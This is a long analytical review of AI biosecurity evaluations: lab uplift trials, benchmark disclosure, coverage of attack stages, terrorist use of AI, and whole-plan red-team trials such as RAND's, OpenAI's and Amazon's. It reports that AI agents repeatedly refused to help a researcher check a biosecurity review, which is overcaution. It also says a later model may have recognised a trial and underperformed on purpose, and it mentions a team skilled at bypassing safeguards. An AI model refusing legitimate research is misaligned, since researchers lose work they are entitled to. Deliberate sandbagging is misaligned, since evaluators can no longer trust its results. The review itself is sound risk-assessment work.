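A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks casts doubt on what many people concluded from the trial, that hands-on skill is the real obstacle and written advice cannot replace it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) looked at the DNA-assembly task, where participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method before doing any work by hand.

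In the AI group, 60 of the 77 participants requested materials, and 12 completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 participants as having requested the right materials, but this overstates how many knew what to do, because many requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues counted what each person used in their last attempt, only 33 had the right components, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count.

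If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose correctly may also be more careful at the bench. The recount also covers only the AI group. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, so people with the internet alone may have made the same mistakes just as often. The analysis explains why the models didn't help more, but it doesn't give a new estimate of uplift.

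The trial's main implication is that a repeat with newer models could well find more uplift, although nobody knows how much. The models in the trial often gave wrong advice on a decision that people could make entirely at a desk, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 2026 models also cope better with badly written prompts.

The recount also shows that a broad heading can obscure differences within a stage. "Production" included both a decision and a manual skill, and the task's single pass rate combined them. To find out where a model helps, an evaluator has to record progress within each stage as well as between stages.

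### What outsiders can see

An outsider can judge which stages a test covers only if the developer describes the test. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin helped write STREAM, so the comparison was not fully independent, but the team sent its judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

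Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, but single evaluations usually met far fewer. The best-described evaluations met 5 of 19 applicable criteria for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4. No report included an example question, a full account of how testers had prompted the model, or concrete conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusions.

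The lack of example questions is the biggest obstacle to working out which stages an evaluation covers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning, or which steps they covered, so the set might have covered deployment thoroughly or not at all.

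Missing detail can also hide a change in a model's ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 each scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio used a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and found a difference that the single-answer format had hidden, with o3 scoring 44% and o1 scoring 35%.

STREAM's criteria include explaining the capabilities and threat model behind each evaluation, but not naming the stage of an attack that the evaluation covers. STREAM could add this as a criterion. Naming the stage would take developers one line per test, and it would be safe because the broad stages are already public.

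Reed and colleagues looked only at benchmarks and left out human trials and red teaming, the methods most likely to test the operational stages. The companies have since published new reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on chemical and biological evaluations, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) places biology in a wider domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information risks. The 2025 comparison can't be used to judge how much these newer reports disclose.

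Even a determined outsider has trouble putting the public evidence together. For *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner tried to check a draft against its sources with a team of AI agents, but nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner went back to rereading by hand. This suggests that safeguards against misuse can also slow research on the risk.

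### Coverage by stage

The table below shows which of five broad stages of an attack each of the main evaluations tests. "In part" means the evaluation covers some of the work at that stage. "Not tested" means its published design leaves the stage out. "Not disclosed" means the public description is too vague to tell whether the evaluation covers the stage.

The complaint that evaluations neglect the non-biological parts of the threat holds up best, because only the GPT-4o trial clearly reaches deployment and none of the evaluations clearly tests target selection or hiding from investigators. The complaints that questions are scattered and that evaluations treat all attackers alike have weakened, because ABC-Bench links its tasks and OpenAI distinguishes novices from experts. A gap in the table may partly reflect how hard operational stages are to test, and is not evidence that models are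 weak at that stage. It also does not prove that nobody has tested the stage privately, as the undisclosed experiments by Ackerman and colleagues show.

| Evaluation | Ideation | Acquisition and production | Target selection | Deployment | Concealment and evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench, by Liu and colleagues | Not tested | In part | Not tested | Not tested | Supplier checks only |
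| RAND's tests of agents | Not tested | In part | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues | Not tested | In part | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Benchmarks for GPT-6.2 Astra, by SecureBio | Not tested | In part | Not tested | Not tested | Supplier checks only |
| Simulated laboratory work for GPT-6.2 Astra, described by Turner | Not tested | In part | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
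| Expert ideation exercise for GPT-6.2 Astra, described by Turner | In part | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Human trial of GPT-4o, by OpenAI | In part | In part | Not disclosed | In part | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's 33 private questions, described by Reed and colleagues | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

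## Does it matter if the planning stages are left out?

The gaps in testing at target selection, deployment and concealment would be harmless if attackers rarely had trouble at those stages, or if models couldn't help with them. The argument that the gaps matter runs like this:

1. Attackers often fail for reasons that have little to do with laboratory work.
2. AI models can help with the things those attackers get wrong.
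3. Tests of laboratory knowledge and skill don't register that help.
4. So these tests can understate the risk from a model.

### How often attackers fail outside the laboratory

Too few biological attacks have occurred to show where they usually fail, so Righetti's (2025) report for the research organisation GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, collects rates from other attacks and crimes. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. The operational obstacles it lists are obtaining materials, setting up a working laboratory, avoiding the police and releasing the agent. Setting up a laboratory is partly technical work, and the list doesn't include choosing a target.

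| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that succeeded | 263 of 581 (45%) |
| The same, individuals only | 21 of 82 (26%) |
| The same, biological weapons only | 26 of 130 (20%) |
| The same, individuals seeking biological weapons | 10 of 48 (21%) |
| Terrorists interested in a biological weapon in the 20th century who acquired one | 8 of 14 (57%) |
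| Lone attackers who disclosed something about their plans | 21%, 26% or 76%, depending on the study |
| Terrorist attacks that killed anyone | 25% in Europe, 11% in the United States |

The first four rows come from a database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups. They record whether someone obtained a weapon, but not whether they deployed it. They also combine different kinds of failure. Someone who couldn't do the science and someone the police arrested early would both count among the 38 individuals who failed to get a biological weapon.

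Selection bias affects these rows too. Righetti suspects that the database favours successes because they are easier to observe than failed attempts, in which case the true success rates are lower. On the other hand, some attempts involved closely monitored substances, which may be harder to get than ordinary biological equipment. The numbers are also small. Even if the 48 individuals were a random sample, the true rate could lie between about 12% and 34%.

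The figures for disclosure vary mainly because the studies defined it differently. The 26% is the share of lone attackers who divulged specific intentions, and the 21% is the share who shared some details of the planned attack. The 76% covers any kind of leak, which could include remarks too vague for anyone to act on. Someone can also tell a friend and still carry out the attack, so a disclosure rate isn't a failure rate. Researchers mostly learn about lone attackers from arrests, trials and the attacks themselves. The data therefore leave out people who told nobody and gave up, which makes disclosure look more common than it is. They also leave out remarks that a friend never reported, which makes it look less common.

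One finding in the same report suggests that avoiding the police may not be so hard. In one study, lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days (about five years) between their first preparatory act and their arrest. Righetti points out that nobody knows how much illegal activity took place in that time.

The death rates are the weakest analogy, because they measure poor planning only if most attackers meant to kill, and many attackers target property.

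From all this, Righetti estimates that about 20% of novices would succeed operationally, with a range of 10% to 60%. The estimate is higher for novices who could also do the laboratory work, because they are probably more capable or more determined than most. This adjusted figure is 50% in the report's text but 26% in the table beside it. On either figure, at least half of the novices who had mastered the laboratory work would fail somewhere else. The estimate is a judgement based on rough comparisons, but the premise only requires that such failures be common, which they probably are.

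### AI in the planning of real attacks

People planning violence now use AI. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit based in London, tracks public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. In one example, the organisation found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, 2026). *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, covers only plots in Europe and North America and identifies at least eleven since the beginning of 2025.

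The 70 deaths occurred in attacks where someone had used AI, but the tracker's totals don't show how many would have occurred without it. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) reviewed the attacks and plots of 2025 and found limited evidence that AI had substantially improved the outcome compared with traditional methods. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) had already concluded that no public case showed AI providing a capability that would have been difficult to get another way. Wells also expected AI to turn up in more investigations simply because more people use it every day.

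The best evidence of a real benefit comes from interviews in northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both of the group's main factions were using AI for tactical planning, operational security and reviews after missions, as well as for weapons. Juelich found that they had adopted it faster and more systematically than earlier research had suggested, which seems to conflict with Wells's account of slow, experimental adoption. The interviews rely on memory and have no comparison group, and an insurgent army isn't much like a lone attacker. Still, the factions' routine use of AI suggests that they thought it was useful.

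Tech Against Terrorism also gave 27 models almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist use, and judged that about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search. CBS News reported in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) that three in five models failed the organisation's terrorism safety test, in research that it shared later. Comparing responses with a web search is better than having no baseline, but these tests judged what models wrote and did not compare people planning with a model to people planning without one.

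Kempkey and colleagues give a plausible reason why a model might help with planning in particular. A model can answer questions, which a manual can't, and the attacker doesn't have to risk leaking the plan by talking to a human mentor. If they are right, models could reduce the disclosures that now give some attackers away.

Using a model can also leave evidence. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that this evidence may give advance warning of an attack. The shooter in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, write that OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the local police, but the company did not do so. If this is accurate, the safety team saw the warning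 signs, but it remains unclear whether companies can turn such signs into a reliable safeguard.

Most of the cases these sources describe in any detail are bombings, shootings and stabbings. Applying them to biological attacks means assuming that help with choosing a target or keeping a secret carries over from one weapon to another. That assumption seems reasonable for generic planning but less so for deployment, which depends much more on the weapon.

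### Would a laboratory test pick up the help?

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials for their trial, and a laboratory trial can't measure how much AI helps with obstacles that the researchers have removed. Righetti estimates operational success separately for this reason.

Laboratory tests might still give an indirect warning, because a model that is getting better at biology is probably getting better at planning too. A model's willingness to help is harder to infer from one topic to another. Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused about 80% of requests on one weapons topic but only about a third on several others. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will also refuse to help someone avoid notice. Government reviews are unlikely to cover the missing planning stages, because according to Tech Against Terrorism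 they concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary.

Leaving out the operational stages can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If 10% of novices could complete the laboratory work with a model's help, fewer than 10% could carry out an attack, since some would fail at other stages, so the laboratory result overstates how many people could succeed. It also leaves out any help the model gives with those other stages, which understates how much difference the model makes. The argument at the start of this section establishes only the understatement, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

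### The case for concentrating on the laboratory

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought the operational obstacles were much easier to overcome than the laboratory ones. Righetti rates the laboratory work as hard and none of the four operational obstacles above medium difficulty. If most people capable of making a weapon could manage the operational stages unaided, a model could add little to those stages.

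Some arithmetic strengthens this objection. If 50% of the people who can do the laboratory work would also succeed operationally, perfect operational help could at most double the number of successful attackers. If only 26% would, it could multiply the number by a little under four. By contrast, Righetti estimates that only about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics could do the laboratory work, so perfect help there could in principle multiply the number by 100. An evaluator who can run only one test should probably test the laboratory work.

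Al-Qaeda's history also supports the objection. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* notes that the group invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to demonstrate a serious capability. Al-Qaeda could plan complicated attacks, so a lack of planning ability doesn't seem to have held it back.

Another problem is that much operational knowledge is generic and already public. If a search engine provides the same help as AI, uplift is small by definition. The same article says that terrorists have been able to research targets from their laptops for years, and that AI currently offers them efficiency more than new capabilities. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic similarly say their chatbots' answers about biology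 reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

These are good objections, and they make it unlikely that operational help is the main danger from today's models. But there are several replies.

The interviewees were mostly experts in biology and biosecurity. Cornish's observation that each profession sees only part of a crime applies to them too, so they may know the difficulties of laboratory work far better than those of staying hidden for months. Even so, they stressed that many lone attackers are incompetent and prone to operational mistakes. Their ratings are also for attacks with a contagious agent, which can spread on its own after release. With other agents, the attacker must do more of the work at deployment, so the ratings may be too low.

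The arithmetic about perfect help gives only the maximum uplift a model could provide. In Hong and colleagues' trial, mid-2025 models produced no detectable uplift on the main laboratory outcome, let alone a hundredfold increase. Planning is largely reading, writing and making decisions, which suit a chatbot better than bench work does. A model might therefore come closer to its maximum uplift outside the laboratory than inside it, even though the maximum outside is smaller.

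People can't necessarily use information just because it is public. The novices in the search-only group of Hong and colleagues' trial could use the whole internet except AI models, and 71 of 76 failed to complete the core tasks. Something similar could be true of planning, but this would have to be shown, since planning may be easier to learn from public sources. Kempkey and colleagues give the sceptics some support, noting that instructions for making bombs have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because carrying out a plan remained difficult.

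The reply to the claim that laboratory skill is the binding limit concerns what happens if AI weakens that limit. At present, the few people who can do the laboratory work are unusually capable, so they would probably do well at the other stages too. AI could change who they are. Take an invented group of 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 100 are careful and 900 are careless:

| | Careful (100 people) | Careless (900 people) |
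|---|---|---|
| Succeed in the laboratory without AI | 30% | 1% |
| Succeed in the laboratory with AI | 30% | 20% |
| Succeed at everything else | 60% | 10% |

Without AI, 39 people get through the laboratory work, and about 19 of them (48%) also manage everything else. With AI, 210 people do, but most of them are careless, and only 36 (17%) manage everything else. Operational obstacles therefore stop more than four-fifths of the people who reach them, compared with about half without AI.

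Help outside the laboratory would then matter much more. If a second model doubled the careless group's success at everything else, from 10% to 20%, it would add about one successful attacker without laboratory help and 18 with it. So it could be right to neglect the operational stages while models give poor laboratory help, but this could become a mistake soon after they improve. The effect depends on laboratory success reflecting ability or effort. As Righetti notes, if success is mostly luck, the people who succeed in the laboratory will be no better than anyone else at the remaining stages.

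### Confidence and intent

So far the number of people who try has been fixed, but a model could change that as well. Kempkey and colleagues express the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

They consider it a realistic possibility that AI help with planning will raise both the attempt rate and the success rate in the near term, and likely that it will do so as AI systems become better at acting on their own. These judgements don't cover how large the increases would be.

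Like Ackerman and colleagues, Righetti thinks people may be more likely to try if they are confident of success. Someone who expects a weapon to take a year, with a 1% chance of success, is less likely to try than someone who expects it to take three months, with a 20% chance. GovAI accordingly assumes in its risk model that novices would try twice as often if AI could coach them through both the laboratory work and the operational planning.

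Whether someone attempts an attack depends on how likely they think the whole plan is to succeed. Help with planning could therefore encourage them even if the laboratory work remained just as hard. It could also discourage them if an accurate answer showed them how much work was involved.

A model might even increase the number of attempts without being useful to the attackers. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* uses the term "false affordance" for a tool that only seems to help its user. More attempts would still be bad even if they were no more likely to succeed, since a failed attack can hurt people. However, each attempt also gives the police evidence to find.

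There is a little evidence on how AI affects confidence. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." In Hong and colleagues' trial, by contrast, faith in the models fell among the people who used them and rose among those who couldn't. If would-be attackers react in the same way, AI may do more to make people willing to start than to keep them going. But both sources may be poor guides to how attackers would react, since the trial's volunteers were doing harmless work and the fighter was describing a war.

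Models might also affect intent more directly, by drawing people towards violence. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, describes AI as a "radicalisation environment" and thinks the usual ways of watching for extremists may no longer be enough. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is more sceptical and argues that radicalisation remains a social process that technology can assist but rarely causes.

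Almost all of Righetti's interviewees agreed that wanting to cause an epidemic is exceptionally rare to begin with. Most terrorists aren't trying to kill as many people as possible, and Kempkey and colleagues add that groups with close ties to local people risk losing their support if they use indiscriminate violence. That risk is smaller for people acting alone, because they have fewer allies.

Because attacks are so rare, researchers could not detect a change in intent from attack records for a very long time. Righetti's historical estimate is based on roughly two science graduates in 30 years who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could. If AI doubled that rate, there would be about four in the next 30 years, which could easily happen by chance. Researchers could learn something much sooner by asking participants in planning trials, before and after they use a model, how likely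 they think such a plan is to succeed.

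## What have tests of whole attack plans found?

In 2023, researchers ran the first whole-plan trials, in which experts grade written attack plans. The early trials were too small to detect anything but large effects.

### RAND's teams and OpenAI's five tasks

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams of three researchers played the attackers. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two others also had a language model from the summer of 2023, which the report calls LLM A or LLM B. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility.

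Mouton and colleagues combined the operations and biology scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because a plan has to work in both respects. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was √(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37, well below the ordinary average of 2.88.

| Average score | Internet alone | LLM A | LLM B | Change with a model | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
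| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | +0.31 | 0.41 |
| Combined | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the experts judged no plan satisfactory. But the comparison involved only 12 teams, so it could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference as small as 0.22. The usual rule is that the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, which implies about twenty times as many.

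The largest gain was in operations, where teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than teams without a model (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues think this difference could be random variation, and it is too weak to establish uplift. Still, a test of biology alone would have missed this possible gain, because LLM A's teams scored slightly lower on biology than teams without a model. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, so the scores partly reflect its refusals.

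RAND added three teams to one scenario, outside the main comparison. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked lowest and third-lowest of the 15. The third team, which was skilled at bypassing models' safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24, but it got its main ideas from published research and hardly relied on the model. Only four experts scored that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even allowing for this, a team's membership seems to have mattered more than its access to a model. Because there was only one team for each combination of scenario and tools, RAND could not separate the two effects.

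OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each participant worked individually on five separate tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release. Graders who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

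With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. The experts used a version that would not refuse, while the students used the ordinary one, so the trial can't show whether experts benefit more from a model than students do.

Neither gain was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five stages and two groups make 50 comparisons, which would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction for this reason. OpenAI also pointed out that such methods guard against false alarms, whereas in safety testing a missed danger may be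 much worse.

OpenAI based each of its five tasks on a different agent to limit the information hazard, so even five perfect answers would not have formed a complete plan for one attack. The scoring also hid some partial progress. Participants who missed a preliminary step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it, and Walsh notes that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

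### What changed after 2024

Both trials used models that are now more than three years old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that OpenAI gave its ChatGPT Agent a "High" rating for biology because it might meaningfully help novices. More recently, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models' latest gains have come mainly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

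These are judgements about what models can do, and they don't compare people with and without a model. OpenAI still uses its five stages, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes them as the basis of a question set for testing models on their own. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, long-form questions of this kind have saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the questions no longer distinguish between them.

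In 2025, Anthropic ran trials with eight to ten people in each group and reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Groups that small can produce large ratios by chance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* ranks Anthropic's trials as the most relevant to risk among the evaluations it compares, but describes them as not standardized. It also notes that results dipped for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and suggests that the model may have recognised the trial and underperformed.

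### A trial with more than 500 novices

In July 2026, Amazon and Nemesys Insights, one of the two companies behind the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, published a far larger trial. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tested a model that the developer had not yet released. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, whom they also call "red teams". (The group sizes they give add up to 531.)

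Except in the nuclear part, participants needed some education in the relevant science. The researchers left out people with none, on the grounds that they couldn't act on a model's advice, and people with a lot, who might not need it. They then divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups, all of which could use the internet:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) | Size in biology |
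|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan without the model | Revised the plan with the model | 45 |
| B | Wrote a plan without the model | Did not attend | 45 |
| C | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not attend | 49 |

This arrangement let the researchers measure two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the help a model gives someone planning from scratch. They measured it by comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is the help a model gives someone improving an existing plan. They measured it by comparing Group A's plans before and after revision. Earlier trials had not separated the two in this way.

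In the revisionist comparison, however, no group revised its plans without the model, so Group A's improvements could have come from the model, from four extra hours of work or from a night's sleep. Because the extra time and rest could have improved the plans even if the model didn't help, they weaken a finding of revisionist uplift and strengthen a finding of none.

Two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. More experts were added when the scores were far apart. The technical experts rated each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The operational experts rated how likely the attacker was to complete the non-scientific work at each stage, and how likely security forces were to stop the plot at that point. Both groups also judged the plan as a whole.

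The rating for being stopped, which covers every stage, is the closest any of these trials came to measuring concealment. The experts also scored each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so a serious mistake in production could not lower the score for deployment, whereas an early mistake in one of OpenAI's tasks could lower the score for the rest of that task.

The conclusion gives the number of experts as 67, but the method section lists 46 technical experts and 32 operational ones, a total of 78. The radiological and nuclear experts were probably largely the same people, which would explain the difference. If all 11 of them worked on both types of weapon, the total is 67.

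### Results for four types of weapon

The researchers counted uplift as material only if the difference on at least one measure was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and the gain was at least 10% of the scale, such as one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Both conditions had to hold for generative uplift and for revisionist uplift.

They added several secondary tests. One was whether experts rated at least 10% of the model-assisted work as equal to or better than an expert's. Another compared the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the success rate of past plots, which the table gives in brackets.

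| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Expert-level ratings | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (past rate 55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

(For nuclear weapons, "delivery" means obtaining and smuggling the material.)

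Biology showed no material uplift, and the researchers considered it the least concerning of the four. The 19% figure doesn't contradict this, because experts rated only work done with the model, and nobody knows how much of the unassisted work would have earned the same rating. (The researchers describe the rated items as plans in one place and as conversations with the model in another.) In the chemical results, experts rated 69% of the model-assisted work as expert-level, yet the trial found no technical uplift, so high ratings don't necessarily mean the model helped.

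The chemical part did find operational uplift when participants revised their plans, similar to the faint operational gain for LLM A in RAND's trial. But this uplift appeared only in the comparison that didn't control for extra time, and the researchers say elsewhere that it only "approached" the material threshold. The result is a good reason to repeat the test with a group that revises its plans unaided.

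The radiology result seems inconsistent with the rule, which requires both generative and revisionist uplift. The written results describe significant generative uplift on technical measures but no accompanying revisionist gain. Technical experts gave revised radiological plans a 17% chance of delivery, compared with 28% for plans that participants wrote with the model from the start. Different people wrote the two sets of plans, so this doesn't prove that revision was useless, but it doesn't support revisionist uplift either. The researchers also report that in at least one field the generative and revisionist comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

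After the trial, the developer added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This result is less reassuring if the retest was smaller than the trial, because a smaller test is less likely to produce a significant result even if nothing has changed.

### How the past rates affect the verdicts

The comparison with past plots is less solid than the main test. In the database the researchers used, 23 of 89 biological plots (26%) led to the use of an agent, compared with 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%). The radiological baseline was therefore much lower, and the radiological result of 23% would have fallen below the biological baseline.

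The biological bar for mass casualties depends on a judgement call. No past biological plot had caused as many casualties as the trial's scenario called for, so the researchers counted four plots with lower totals, which gave a bar of 4%. If they had counted only plots that reached the target, as they did for chemical weapons, the bar would have been zero and the biological plans would have cleared it.

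The two kinds of expert also disagreed sharply about the biological plans:

| Average estimate for model-assisted biological plans | Technical experts | Operational experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of delivery | 7% | 25% |
| Chance of mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% |

The researchers used the lower estimate in each case, which is sensible because bad science is enough to ruin a plan. But the operational experts' estimates would have put the plans within a percentage point of the 26% bar for delivery and far above the bar for mass casualties. The conclusion that the biological plans were unreliable therefore depends on the technical experts' estimates.

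The disagreement supports the view of Righetti's interviewees that the laboratory work was the harder part, because the people who knew most about what goes wrong outside the laboratory were more optimistic about these plans. They may also have been the least able to spot a scientific mistake, so their figures are probably too high for the plans as a whole.

### Why the biological result is weaker than it sounds

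The researchers chose the agent, target and event for participants. This made the plans comparable, but it means the trial provides no evidence about whether a model helps people make those choices.

Participants also saw a sample plan, then filled in a form that took them through the stages of an attack in order. Knowing which steps an attack involves is part of what a novice lacks, and a model could supply it. Giving everyone this structure may have reduced the model's measured advantage, so an attacker without it could gain more from a model than the test showed.

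The six-hour limit could have made the model seem more or less useful than it would be with more time. RAND's teams had up to 80 hours per person, and a real attacker might have months. A model that saves time should be especially useful when time is short, but a novice may not get far enough in six hours to reach the problems where detailed advice would help. The researchers also asked the experts to forgive brevity when they were fairly sure that the writer could have supplied the missing detail. That was fair to rushed participants, but it also gave some of them credit for things they had not written.

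Nobody carried out the plans, so every score is a forecast. The Amazon researchers acknowledge the limitation and regard it as unavoidable.

The sample was large for this kind of research but too small to rule out modest effects. The generative comparison in biology involved 49 plans with the model and 90 without. By a standard calculation, samples of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. With the correction for multiple comparisons, the difference must be larger to have the same chance of being detected.

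The joint rule makes a real effect even harder to confirm. Suppose a model helps in both ways, and each comparison has a 70% chance of detecting its effect. If the comparisons were independent, both would detect an effect only 49% of the time. The real figure would probably be a little higher, because both comparisons use Group A's first-day plans, and a weak batch would exaggerate both kinds of uplift.

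A more serious problem is that a model might help in only one of the two ways. The researchers concluded that generative and revisionist uplift are fundamentally different, which is a strong argument against requiring both. Someone starting from nothing needs only generative help, but under the rule even a huge amount of it would not count as material uplift. The rule makes sense for confirming that an effect is real. As a warning system, it has the weakness OpenAI identified in 2024, which is that it avoids false alarms but misses some dangers.

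The biological result is still the best evidence available on whole plans. This model probably didn't greatly improve novices' plans for the attack they were given, but the result doesn't rule out a moderate improvement, and a newer model might do better.

### Bacterial questions, category by category

The schema's designers have also built a benchmark, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), that includes the choices Amazon's participants never had to make. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe how they collected more than 7,000 candidate questions by writing new ones, red teaming and searching existing benchmarks. They had 1,010 left after removing duplicates, poor questions and those that gave no sign of uplift.

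In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) put these questions to one model with its safeguards on. The model refused only 8.1% of them. Experts rated the answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and danger to the public. The table shows the share of answers that scored at least 6, the more cautious of two thresholds. The numbers of answers in each category are calculated from the published percentages.

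| Category | Answers | Accurate | Complete | Security concern | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 173 | 87.9% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 8.7% |
| Target selection | 62 | 83.9% | 46.8% | 24.2% | 12.9% |
| Agent determination | 159 | 86.8% | 36.5% | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Acquisition | 208 | 88.9% | 46.6% | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| Production | 318 | 89.9% | 41.8% | 17.9% | 9.7% |
| Weaponization | 119 | 86.6% | 52.9% | 18.5% | 16.0% |
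| Delivery and execution | 142 | 86.6% | 47.9% | 25.4% | 14.1% |
| Attack enhancement | 18 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Operational security | 29 | 72.4% | 31.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

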